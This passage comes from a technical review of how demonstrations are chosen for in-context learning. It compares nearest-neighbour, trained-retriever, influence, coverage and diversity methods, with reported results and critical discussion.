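The best-known lookup mechanism in transformers is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again, the head attends to the word after the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more probable. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form early in training, at about the time models become much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads reduced this ability in small models, but the evidence for large ones was mostly correlational.

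An induction head finds matching text and repeats what came next, which explains how a model could copy the label from a demonstration identical to the query. Copying the label from a paraphrase needs a looser match, closer to the vote with a moderate β. Han and colleagues also point out that Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning differently, as how much better a model predicts later words in a text than earlier ones. A model can improve on this measure by picking up names and phrases, without learning a task from demonstrations.

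Han and colleagues looked for the vote directly by examining GPT-J's attention on SST-2 film reviews. When the model answered, much of the attention went to the end of the query and the start of the prompt, but some heads concentrated on the demonstrations' labels. The researchers averaged the labels using each head's attention weights and compared the result with the model's answer. The best of the 448 heads matched GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time and the gold label 86.4% of the time. On five other datasets, the best head for each matched the model's answers 63 to 84% of the time.

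These figures are somewhat inflated because, with 448 heads and only two or three possible labels, some heads will match well by chance. The single head that did best across all six datasets still matched 62 to 82% of the answers, which is harder to explain by chance. But a match doesn't show that the head produced the answer, since earlier layers may already have encoded the sentiment and caused the head to attend to reviews with the same label. A stronger test would disable the best-matching heads and check whether nearest neighbours still outperform random demonstrations.

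To test what the attention weights measure, Han and colleagues also ran GPT-J on each text alone and compared its next-word predictions. Heads that matched the model's answers well also tended to attend more to demonstrations whose predictions were similar to the query's, though the correlations were not high. Similarity inside the model may therefore differ from what an encoder measures. On SST-2, a vote weighted by GPT-J's best head was 78.9% accurate, close to the full model's 80.5% in that comparison. With weights from either of two general sentence encoders, the vote was 50 to 52% accurate, no better than guessing and much like the neighbours' majority vote on IMDB with a general encoder.

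In the same comparison, the best head's vote reached 97.4% on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, while GPT-J itself scored 38.3%. A gap this large suggests an error in the data or the scoring, so the other accuracies also deserve some caution.

If a model just looks up relevant demonstrations when it answers, the demonstrations should need little information from one another. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), using a version of Llama 2 adapted to read 32,000 tokens and BANKING77, a dataset with 77 labels. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to every demonstration. With blocks of 50 demonstrations, the model reached 95% of the performance it had with full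 attention.

Bertsch and colleagues concluded that large numbers of demonstrations help mainly because the model can retrieve relevant ones, not because it combines them into a better general rule. Consistent with this, adding more blocks of demonstrations greatly improved performance once each block held about 10. If attention can find relevant demonstrations in a long prompt, selecting them beforehand should matter less, and the advantage of selection did shrink as they added demonstrations.

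However, the demonstrations were far from isolated, since with blocks of 50, a demonstration could attend to as many as 199 others. With blocks of fewer than 10, performance fell almost to zero, even though the query could still attend to every demonstration. A simple vote would still work there, because each input and label would be available separately. The model seems able to use demonstrations only if they can draw some context from one another, perhaps to establish what the task is or which part of each one is the label. Adding blocks also includes more of the possible labels, since 50 demonstrations can cover at most 50 of the 77. Part of the improvement could therefore come from having the right label in the prompt at all, rather than from finding a more similar example.

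A simple vote also doesn't explain why the order of demonstrations matters, because a weighted average is the same in any order. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label in the prompt lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on CLINC150, a dataset with about 150 types of request. They explain that the model needs a demonstration to be near others with different labels to represent it well. This fits the result with small blocks and suggests that any lookup uses representations that depend on the rest of the prompt.

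### Tasks built on arbitrary strings

Another way to separate lookup from prior knowledge is to use meaningless text, because a model can't answer from knowledge about it. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, discuss ICLEval, a benchmark of 12 tasks that replaces factual content with hash strings, which are random-looking sequences of characters. Some tasks require the model to find a string and copy what follows it, while others require it to infer a rule from the demonstrations, such as how to reorder a list or remove repeated items.

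Saglam and Kalogerias argue that embeddings of such strings carry no information about the task, so choosing demonstrations by embedding similarity would be no better than choosing at random. They infer that similarity selection works on ordinary text partly by picking examples where the model's existing knowledge is already useful, rather than by making the model better at learning from demonstrations. They did not test this argument by comparing selected demonstrations with random ones on the benchmark.

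The first part of the argument is plausible for embeddings that measure meaning, but it doesn't apply to every kind of similarity. When the task is to find a string and copy what follows, the most useful demonstration is the one that contains the same string. An exact text search would find it, while random selection from a large pool would usually miss it. For tasks that depend on a rule, demonstrations with similar strings would probably help much less. Even then, a list of the same length or with the same pattern of repeats might be a better demonstration than a random one.

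The second part doesn't follow from the first. A weighted vote would also gain nothing from selecting similar demonstrations if the similarity score carried no information, whether or not the model had any relevant knowledge. The argument shows that selection needs a meaningful measure of similarity, but not whether, on ordinary text, that similarity helps a model recall relevant knowledge or find a label to copy.

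The scores on these tasks show that models can do more than copy an answer from a similar demonstration. With the standard five-demonstration prompts, Llama 3.1 8B removed repeated items correctly in 75% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 70% and Gemma 2 2B in 24%. The correct output consists of strings from the query, so a vote among the demonstrated outputs could not have produced it. The models may have recognized a familiar operation and applied it to new strings, as the task-identification account predicts. They may also have used attention at each step to find the next string to copy, which would be a lookup within the query rather than among similar demonstrations.

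## What do trained retrievers learn to choose?

Nearest-neighbour selection assumes that demonstrations should resemble the query. To train a retriever, researchers instead measure which demonstrations raised a language model's chance of the right answer, then train a selection model to find more of the same kind. Trained retrievers can therefore test the assumption. If it is right, the demonstrations that helped should resemble the query. If another property matters more, such as clear wording or a particular label, the retriever can learn to select for that instead.

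### Learning from demonstrations that helped

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, introduced a widely copied method called EPR (Efficient Prompt Retriever). It trains on the pool, where the outputs are known. For each pool example with input x and output y, it works as follows:

1. **Propose candidates.** BM25 finds the 50 other pool examples whose outputs share the most words with y.
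2. **Score them.** A language model reads one candidate e as the only demonstration, followed by x. The candidate's score is P(y | e, x), the probability of the correct output.
3. **Label them.** The five candidates with the highest scores become positive examples and the five with the lowest become negative ones.
4. **Train by contrast.** One encoder turns x into a vector, and another does the same for a whole demonstration, including its output. Training raises the dot product sim(x, e) for a positive example and lowers it for negative ones.
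5. **Select.** For a new query, the retriever takes the demonstrations with the highest dot products until the prompt is full. It no longer needs the output.

Step 4 minimizes the loss

L = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, e⁻))) ]

where e⁺ is a positive example and the sum runs over the negative ones. Suppose there is one negative example and both dot products are 2. The fraction is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the dot products to 4 and 1, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

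Rubin and colleagues used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, both to score candidates and to answer queries. In Break, the model splits a question into steps. In MTOP, it turns a spoken command into a formal query, and in SMCalFlow it turns a request about calendars, weather or places into a short program. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs.

| Selection method | Break | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
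|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Nearest inputs, SBERT | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Nearest inputs, BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Retriever trained on word overlap between outputs | 25.7 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Nearest outputs, BM25 with the gold output | 32.3 | 58.9 | 47.3 |

EPR beat BM25 by 6 to 11 points and SBERT, which was not trained on these tasks, by 10 to 16. But BM25 achieved about 80% of EPR's gain over random selection on each dataset, so most of the benefit came from simple word matching. EPR, which was trained on GPT-Neo's scores, also worked for larger models without retraining. On a sample of 1,000 MTOP queries, GPT-3 scored 62.6 with EPR and 52.5 with BM25.

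The method in the bottom row of the table searches with the query's gold output, so it can't be used in practice. EPR did better on two of the three datasets without seeing that output, so it must have learned more than which outputs share words. For example, one Break query asks for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. EPR's top choice asks for the code of the city with the most students, while the retriever trained on output overlap chose a question about the destination with the fewest flights. The question about flights is closer in topic, but the one about students needs the same steps as the query, which are to count something for each place, find the place with the highest or lowest count, and return its code. GPT-Neo answered correctly only with EPR's choices.

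Rubin and colleagues then masked names and other details to see how often GPT-Neo reused the structure of a demonstration's output. On MTOP it did so for 84.5% of queries and got 71.6% of those right, compared with 23.4% of the rest. On Break it did so for 41.1% of queries and got 58.0% of those right, compared with 14.5% of the rest. A demonstration with the right structure therefore seems very useful, although queries with common structures may also be easier.

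### Resemblance in inputs and outputs

In *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined what EPR learns on ten datasets, five for classification and five for generating text or code. They concluded that it combines surface and semantic similarity in proportions that depend on the task. Their evidence comes from BERT, the 12-layer encoder from which EPR's training starts. Earlier research had found that BERT's lower layers mostly encode wording, the middle ones grammar and the top ones meaning.

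Researchers measured similarity separately with each layer of the original BERT and checked how often the most helpful candidate was among the ten closest matches. The best layer varied by task. They also tested whether the trained retriever and each layer placed the same texts close together. For NL2Bash, where the model turns English into shell commands, the retriever was more similar to the lower layers. This fits the accuracy results, since BM25 scored 58.81 on NL2Bash and nearest neighbours from BERT's top layer scored 52.45. But similarity to a layer doesn't prove that the retriever relies on the same features, and the published comparison rescales the scores, which can make small differences look large.

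They also found that the demonstrations EPR chose had outputs closer to the query's gold output than those chosen by BM25, by BERT or at random, especially in classification, where a similar output means the same label. EPR is given only the query's input, so it has to predict something about the output.

The original method partly builds in this preference. All 50 candidates for an example have outputs similar to y, while many of the negative examples in training come from other examples' candidate lists and usually have different outputs. Comparing positive and negative candidates from the same example's list gives better evidence, and there the positive ones were closer to the example in both input and output. In classification, the copying effect alone could produce this result.

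Liu, Wang and colleagues built a selector based on each finding. These selectors need no language-model calls, whereas EPR needed about 200,000 per task to score its candidates.

- **MLSM** (Multi-level Similarity Maximization) takes three BERT layers that represent different levels of similarity. For each query, it weights them so that their rankings agree as closely as possible. It uses no labels.
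- **TTF** (Test Task Fine-tuning) trains an encoder to predict outputs from inputs, using the pool as training data. It then selects nearest neighbours with that encoder.

The table gives average scores with GPT-Neo and up to 20 demonstrations.

| Selection method | Five classification datasets | Five generation datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.67 | 13.62 |
| Nearest, BM25 | 47.45 | 46.48 |
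| Nearest, BERT | 47.94 | 45.48 |
| MLSM | 49.36 | 48.59 |
| EPR | 55.65 | 53.43 |
| TTF | 61.06 | 48.80 |

On generation tasks, where the output is a program or a command, BM25 achieved 83% of EPR's gain over random selection, much as in Rubin and colleagues' experiments. On classification tasks, where the output is a label, choosing nearest neighbours with BERT achieved only 14% of EPR's gain. Ordinary similarity between inputs thus accounts for most of EPR's gain on generation but little of it on classification.

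TTF's lead on classification suggests that the missing part is information about the label. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task, GPT-Neo scored 55.08 with random demonstrations and 85.08 with TTF. However, an encoder trained to predict labels is already a classifier, so GPT-Neo may do little more than repeat the encoder's prediction. Combining TTF's encoder with MLSM lowered the classification average to 53.69, so mixing in other kinds of similarity seems to have weakened the label information.

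The advantage mostly disappeared with stronger models. On three classification tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 70.2 with random demonstrations, 71.5 with BERT neighbours, 71.1 with EPR and 72.8 with TTF. On four classification tasks with 20 demonstrations, GPT-3.5 averaged 64.6 with BERT neighbours, 63.3 with TTF and 62.6 with EPR. The suggested explanation is that GPT-3.5 could often have answered correctly by itself, but followed the demonstrations when the retriever predicted the wrong output.

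### Whether this is still similarity

EPR's score is usually called a similarity, but it would be called that whatever kind of demonstration it favoured. If "similar" means "close together in a space trained to put helpful demonstrations near the query", then similar demonstrations help by definition. The claim that they help is testable only if similarity can be measured independently of that space, for example by comparing words, meanings or outputs.

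By that measure, the results partly support the belief. Helpful demonstrations had inputs closer to the query than unhelpful ones did, and on tasks with structured outputs, training improved on word matching, though word matching remained useful. But much of the added benefit came from choosing demonstrations that resembled the answer, which is unknown at that point. A retriever that predicts the answer's label or structure has done part of the task before the language model reads the prompt.

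This also explains why trained retrievers transfer poorly. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained EPR on one task and used it on another, it generally did worse than MLSM, especially when one task was classification and the other was generation. A retriever that had learned general similarity should have transferred better than one that had learned to predict a single task's outputs.

EPR is also a limited test because it scores only candidates whose outputs already share words with the correct output. It can't show whether a very different demonstration would have helped just as much.

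### Usefulness without reference to the query

Some methods measure usefulness without comparing demonstrations with the query. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Feng and Tan, 2022) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding choices that lead to good results. The system picks four demonstrations one at a time, and its reward for each is the change in GPT-2's accuracy on 100 labelled examples. It judges each candidate using only the number of demonstrations already chosen and the probabilities GPT-2 gives to the candidate's possible labels. The same four demonstrations then serve every query, so resemblance to individual queries can't explain the gains.

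Averaged over four classification tasks, GPT-2 with 345 million parameters scored 59.6% with random demonstrations. It scored 71.6% when a trained policy chose demonstrations from new examples of a task it had trained on, and 65.4% when the whole task was new. The average gain on new tasks was 5.8 points, but accuracy on SST-2 fell from 66.2% to 61.9%, and the 95% confidence intervals for single tasks were as wide as ±13 points.

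On GPT-3, the same policy changed average accuracy by +1.1 points for Ada, the smallest version tested, −1.6 for Babbage and +1.8 for Curie, the largest. With a correction for the models' bias towards certain labels, the changes were +0.4, 0 and −0.9. The Curie figures come from a single run. Zhang and colleagues couldn't afford to train a policy on GPT-3 itself. Their results therefore show that what the policy learned from GPT-2 transferred badly, but they don't show that the choice of demonstrations makes no difference to larger models.

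Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, used a more direct measure. They drew many random sets of demonstrations, measured the accuracy of each set on 200 development examples, and computed for every pool example e

influence(e) = average accuracy of sets with e − average accuracy of sets without e

If the sets that include an example average 70% accuracy and the others average 68%, the example has an influence of 2 points. The method uses the most influential examples in every prompt. Across nine tasks and seven models with 6 to 30 billion weights, its average rank among seven selection methods was 2.96, where 1 is best. Similarity ranked 4.33 and random selection 4.37. On OpenBookQA, a science question set, LLaMA-13B scored 16.3 points higher with examples from the most influential fifth of the pool than with examples from the least influential fifth.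 Some of the most harmful examples had wrong labels or read unnaturally, so influence partly measures the quality of the examples.

Nguyen and Wong found no relation between influence and similarity (R² = 0.0), but this is weak evidence about nearest-neighbour selection because they measured similarity to the development set as a whole and used one fixed set of demonstrations for all queries. They also illustrated the result with WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. OPT-30B, their largest model, scored only 51 to 55% on that task with every selection method, close to guessing. If other models did as badly, the influence scores on WiC were mostly noise and were unlikely to correlate with similarity.

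### Selectors from 2026

*Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether two user requests have the same intent. The classifier used only two features, the ratio of the requests' lengths and their word overlap, with rare words counting for more. The selector then takes the five pool examples most likely to share the query's label. Training put nearly all the weight on word overlap, with coefficients of 6.5 to 16.9, while those for length were below 0.15 in absolute value. On BANKING77, Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% with the trained selector and 91.9% with word overlap alone. A selector trained to find shared labels was thus almost the same as nearest-neighbour selection, though with only these two features it could hardly have learned anything else.

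On BANKING77, five models averaged 53.6% with random demonstrations and 86.3% with Meta-Sel. Much of this gap probably comes from having the right label in the prompt, since five random demonstrations seldom include it. The gain was much smaller for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which rose from 83.9% to 92.3%.

On CLINC150, however, GPT-OSS-20B scored 91.6% with random demonstrations and 84.6% with Meta-Sel. Wang and Jia suggest that similar wording misled the model, because requests such as setting a reminder and setting a timer sound alike but have different labels. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all eight selection methods in that comparison, including one based on diversity, scored between 78.0 and 85.2%, below the 88.2% for a prompt with no demonstrations. The cause may be something the eight methods had in common, such as how their prompts were built.

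A more recent approach uses a model to predict directly whether a demonstration would help. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (Song, Li and Xu, 2026) retrieved the 20 nearest neighbours of each query and reranked them with Jev, a type of model that gives probabilities for decisions. The reranking replaced many of the demonstrations that nearest-neighbour selection would have used, so the closest neighbours were often not the ones Jev rated most useful.

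To reduce computation, Song and colleagues trained a small network to imitate these judgements. Averaged over five classification datasets, with four demonstrations, the better version of this network beat nearest-neighbour selection by 4.2 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 1.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, the strongest models in the study, the two versions gained 0.6 to 1.8 points. Each of those averages has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The study did not test the strongest models of 2026.

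Jev takes each candidate's label as input along with its text. It may therefore select candidates whose label matches the one it predicts for the query, which would again mean selecting for similar outputs. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) presents a method that instead predicts whether a sampled set of demonstrations will succeed as a whole, and reports that how much careful selection helps depends heavily on the query. In the tests by Song and colleagues, that method beat nearest neighbours on one of four models.

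### Similar and useful demonstrations in robot control

*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates similarity from usefulness most clearly, though it studies robots rather than language tasks. The researchers used a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Each task had 20 demonstrations, which were recordings of the robot completing it. The researchers tried 60 random sets of five demonstrations per task, with ten attempts per set, and used regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then compared ways of choosing five demonstrations, using new starting positions.

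Across 760 attempts on 19 tasks, the robot succeeded 66.4% of the time with the most useful demonstrations, 55.7% with those that looked most like the starting scene, 55.5% with random ones and 43.8% with the least useful ones. Choosing by similarity was therefore almost no better than choosing at random. However, under every condition the model used visual similarity to retrieve four frames from the chosen recordings at each step, so the experiment tested only the effect of which recordings were available.

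A set's similarity to the test scenes was also only weakly correlated with its success, with a mean rank correlation of +0.10 over seven tasks (range −0.14 to +0.33). But 73 to 100% of the spread in success between sets was noise, because each set had only ten attempts. With that much noise, even a perfect relationship would give a measured correlation of at most about 0.5, so the low correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison over 760 attempts. Similarity also beat measured usefulness on 3 of the 19 tasks, by 2.5 to 12.5 points, though 40 attempts per task are too few to tell whether those tasks really differ.

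The demonstrations still had to come from the right task. On 12 tasks included in the model's training, success fell from 87.9% to 1.7% when Li and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with those of another task. They also mixed the recordings of two tasks to test whether choosing by similarity would find the right one. The five most similar recordings all came from the right task when the scenes looked different, but only about half did, no better than chance, when the tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal.

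## When do coverage and diversity beat nearest neighbours?

Nearest-neighbour selection and EPR both score every pool example separately and take the k best, so neither checks whether the chosen demonstrations repeat one another. This matters when no single pool example contains all the parts of a query. For example, to turn the question "How many people live in the largest state that borders Texas?" into a database query, the model has to find the bordering states, pick the largest and look up its population. The table gives invented scores for how well five pool examples illustrate each part.

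| Pool example | Borders | Largest | Population | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Which states border Texas? | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B: Name the states that border Texas. | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| C: Which states border Ohio? | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D: What is the largest state? | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| E: How many people live in Ohio? | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If we use the sum to measure similarity, the three nearest examples are A, B and C, which all illustrate borders. They don't show a model that has never seen this database how to write "largest" or "population". A, D and E cover all three parts, even though D and E are the least similar to the query.

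### Covering the parts of a query

Coverage selection scores the whole set of demonstrations instead of each one. If c(s, z) is how well demonstration z covers part s of the query x, the score of a set Z is

coverage(x, Z) = Σ over parts s of [ max over z in Z of c(s, z) ]

Only the best demonstration for each part counts towards the score. The set A, B, C scores 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, while A, D, E scores 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. A greedy search finds the better set by adding one demonstration at a time. It starts with A. B would then add nothing, and D raises the score most (to 2.0), so the search adds D and then E.

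Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) proposed this score in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* and showed that the usual similarity measures fit into it. For cosine similarity, the parts are the coordinates of the query's embedding, and for BM25, they are the query's words. Coverage can therefore differ from ordinary similarity only from the second demonstration onwards. They also proved that an example adds less to the score the more the set already covers, which guarantees that a greedy search comes within a constant factor of the best possible score.

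Their own method, Set-BSR, uses the query's tokens as the parts. Each token has an embedding that reflects the words around it, and c(s, z) is the similarity between token s and the closest token in demonstration z. One test query was a request for a meeting with Elli and her manager's boss. Cosine similarity retrieved requests for meetings with Elli, none of which involved looking up anyone's manager. Set-BSR's selection included a request to see Alice and her boss, and the program for that request shows how to find a manager.

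The table shows average accuracy for Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model for code, with eight demonstrations on six datasets for turning sentences into programs. In the ordinary tests, the queries resemble the pool. In the others, they mostly combine known parts in ways that the pool rarely or never does, or need longer programs. BSR matches tokens as Set-BSR does but ranks each demonstration separately.

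| Selection method | Ordinary tests | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 65.6 | 41.1 |
| BM25 | 68.9 | 52.8 |
| BSR | 71.5 | 50.9 |
| Set-BSR | 74.4 | 66.2 |

On new combinations, Set-BSR beat cosine similarity by 25.1 points. Matching tokens instead of whole texts added 9.8 points, and choosing the demonstrations as a set added the other 15.3. On ordinary tests, choosing them as a set added only 2.9 points. Smaller models gained less over cosine similarity on new combinations, 6.3 points for GPT-Neo and 13.9 for LLaMA-13B, perhaps because a model also has to be able to put the parts together.

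Outside program writing, choosing the demonstrations as a set gave slightly lower scores than choosing them individually. Averaged over nine classification and reasoning datasets, LLaMA-13B scored 59.6 with cosine similarity, 69.8 with BSR and 67.3 with Set-BSR. BSR's 10-point gain over cosine similarity is hard to interpret because its encoder was trained on MNLI, one of the nine datasets, and its token embeddings may therefore carry information about the labels. Gupta and colleagues compared BSR and cosine similarity with the same encoder only on program writing.

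Their failure cases show two limits of the method. In one arithmetic problem, Codex had to find the total inner volume of three thick-walled boxes. Set-BSR chose a good example about a box, but then covered the word "three" with a problem about the lengths of three sticks, and Codex got the answer wrong. Codex got it right with BSR, whose second example was a problem about window panes. Token matching also ignores labels. For one yes-or-no query whose answer was "No", the top four BSR demonstrations were all labelled "Yes".

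### Covering the parts of the answer

Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, had earlier covered parts of the answer rather than the query. Since the answer is unknown, their method starts with a guess:

1. A small model, T5, trained on the pool, predicts a program for the query, with names and numbers left blank.
2. The method breaks the predicted program into fragments, which are connected pieces of its tree of operations.
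3. Starting with the largest fragment, it takes the pool example most similar to the query among those that contain the fragment.
4. It crosses off every fragment in that example and removes other examples with the same program template from the pool.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has enough demonstrations.

A simpler version covers the words of the query and needs no prediction. The table compares both versions with other methods, using Codex and 24 demonstrations. SMCalFlow-CS contains requests about calendars and about who reports to whom. In its harder test, every query combines the two kinds of request, but the pool has only 32 examples that do. COVR-10 is an artificial dataset with a small vocabulary.

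| Selection method | GeoQuery, ordinary | GeoQuery, longer programs | SMCalFlow-CS, ordinary | SMCalFlow-CS, combined | COVR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.7 | 30.7 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 69.4 |
| Nearest (BM25) | 86.3 | 64.3 | 81.7 | 50.3 | 61.8 |
| Cover query words | 89.0 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| Cover predicted fragments | 88.7 | 72.7 | 86.0 | 73.5 | 64.4 |

Each figure comes from three samples of 100 queries, so gaps of 2 or 3 points on the ordinary tests could be chance. The 23-point gain on combined requests is too large to be chance, and it was 25.5 points on the full test set. On combined requests, four demonstrations chosen to cover fragments also did about as well as 24 nearest neighbours.

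Covering the query's words, which doesn't require predicting the program, achieved 84% of the gain on combined requests (19.4 of 23.2 points). When the pool had no combined examples, T5 got every program wrong, and covering its predicted fragments scored 0.3, compared with 17.0 for nearest neighbours and 35.3 for covering words. When Levy and colleagues let nearest-neighbour selection search with the correct program, it scored 59.6 on combined requests, 14 points below covering predicted fragments, so knowing the program didn't make up for redundancy.

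Covering words worked less well for Gupta and colleagues than for Levy and colleagues. When Gupta and colleagues used BM25 to choose a set of examples that together cover the query's words, instead of ranking each example separately, Codex's average over all the program-writing tests fell from 60.9 to 56.4. The same change raised the average from 59.1 to 64.5 when they used phrases of up to four words. Covering words may have worked better for Levy and colleagues because they take the most similar example that contains a word not yet covered, whereas Gupta and colleagues' greedy search may take any example that contains it, even if the rest of the sentence is very different.

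*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* proposes TopicK, which estimates the topics a query requires and the model's existing knowledge of each. It then adds demonstrations that introduce topics not yet covered, giving priority to those where the model's knowledge is weak. The other coverage methods score a set the same way for every model. If a model can already look up a population, TopicK could leave out example E and use the space for another demonstration.

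### Choosing demonstrations that differ from one another

Diversity selection doesn't need a list of parts. It only requires the demonstrations to differ from one another, usually while staying fairly similar to the query. The simplest version picks them one at a time and gives each candidate z a weighted sum of two scores:

α × (similarity of z to the query) + (1 − α) × (1 − average similarity of z to the demonstrations already chosen)

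Suppose the nearest example is already in the prompt and two candidates remain. The first nearly duplicates that example, with a similarity of 0.88 to the query and 0.95 to the example. The second has a similarity of 0.70 to the query and 0.20 to the example. With α = 0.5, the first scores 0.44 + 0.025 = 0.465 and the second scores 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75, so the method chooses the second, even though it is less similar to the query. The method would choose the near-duplicate only if α were above about 0.81.

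A determinantal point process does something similar for a whole set at once. It puts the similarities between the demonstrations in a square table and uses the table's determinant, which shrinks towards zero as any two demonstrations become alike. For two demonstrations with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², or about 0.10 for the near-duplicates and 0.96 for the more varied pair. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, combined this with similarity to the query:

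score = (1/λ) × (sum of similarities to the query) + log(determinant)

A smaller λ gives more weight to similarity. If the first example has a similarity of 0.90 to the query, the varied pair scores higher at λ = 0.1 (15.96 against 15.47), but the near-duplicates score higher at λ = 0.05 (33.27 against 31.96).

Without training, this method averaged 45.43 across 12 datasets with GPT-Neo, compared with 45.65 for nearest neighbours from the same encoder. It did better on GeoQuery (70.71 against 66.79) and worse on several other tasks. Ye and colleagues then trained the encoder on sets of demonstrations, using GPT-Neo's probability of the correct answer to tell good sets from bad ones. The trained version, CEIL, averaged 56.76, compared with 53.37 for EPR, which is trained on individual demonstrations.

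Most of CEIL's improvement over EPR came from its training rather than from picking a varied set for each query. On six datasets where Ye and colleagues tested both, CEIL beat EPR by 4.0 points on average. Picking plain nearest neighbours with CEIL's encoder still beat EPR by 3.7 points. The explicit penalty for similar demonstrations contributed only about 0.4 points. Learning from whole sets may have taught the encoder which demonstrations work well together.

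Levy and colleagues also tried selecting demonstrations with a determinantal point process. On SMCalFlow-CS with eight combined examples in the pool, this produced prompts with more distinct fragments than their coverage method did (4,212 against 3,647), but with fewer of the fragments needed for the query (76.1% against 86.8%). Its accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 53.3% for coverage and 34.0% for nearest neighbours. Variety therefore helped, but less than covering the fragments needed for the query.

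Diversity can also guide which examples people label. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (Hongjin Su and others, 2022) selects a small, varied set of examples to label, partly based on how confident the model is about them. This requires far fewer labels than ordinary nearest-neighbour selection.

### Four selection rules on nine datasets

Xiao and colleagues ran the broadest test of diversity, comparing random selection, nearest neighbours, a "diverse subset" rule and a "mixed" rule. The diverse subset rule, which follows Su and others, builds one varied set of 100 examples for all queries and takes each query's nearest neighbours from that set. The mixed rule uses the weighted sum above with α = 0.5. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations.

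| Dataset | Task | Random | Nearest | Diverse subset | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 91.31 | 94.13 | 91.50 | 92.75 |
| Amazon | Sentiment of product reviews | 96.38 | 96.24 | 96.18 | 96.43 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, multiple choice | 84.72 | 86.10 | 85.06 | 85.83 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 71.15 | 72.54 | 71.17 | 72.57 |
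| GSM8K | School maths | 82.24 | 81.99 | 82.14 | 81.74 |
| GSM-Plus-Mini | Altered GSM8K problems | 66.90 | 65.30 | 66.92 | 66.12 |
| GeoQuery | Writing SQL | 12.50 | 62.79 | 33.79 | 71.14 |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 75.95 | 73.51 | 75.66 | 73.28 |
| SciQ | Reading comprehension, science | 74.00 | 72.70 | 74.47 | 73.87 |

GeoQuery is the only dataset with a large difference between the mixed rule and nearest neighbours. The mixed rule scored higher there by 8.4 points with Llama, 9.3 with Gemma-2-9B and 11.3 with Mistral-7B. On each of the other eight datasets, it was within 1.4 points of nearest neighbours with all three models. On average, it equalled nearest neighbours with Llama and scored 0.2 points lower with each of the other two models.

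Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on challenging tasks, including mathematics and reading. For reading, their evidence comes from the random and diverse subset rules rather than the mixed rule. The diverse subset rule beat nearest neighbours on both reading datasets with all three models, using either four or eight demonstrations. Most of these gains were below 2.3 points, and several were below 1, but their consistent direction suggests a small real effect. Random selection did about as well on SQuAD, so the benefit there may come from avoiding the nearest examples rather than from deliberately choosing diverse ones.

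Part of the problem on SQuAD seems to be how the encoder measures similarity. SQuAD passages contain a lot of text unrelated to the question, so two inputs can look alike for irrelevant reasons. Xiao and colleagues used another language model to cut this text from the passages in both the pool and the test set. With four demonstrations, random selection's lead over nearest neighbours then shrank from 2.4 to 0.8 points for Llama and from 2.4 to 1.3 for Gemma, and it disappeared for Mistral.

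The GeoQuery gain persisted in larger models. With four demonstrations, the mixed rule added 8.3 points for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 10.9 for one with 70 billion and 11.4 for Gemma-2-27B. The gain was also larger on hard questions, averaging 10.7 points compared with 5.1 on easy ones. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the GeoQuery training set and called a question hard if the fine-tuned model got it wrong. These models all date from 2024, and neither this study nor the earlier ones on coverage tested the strongest models of 2026.

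### Mathematics

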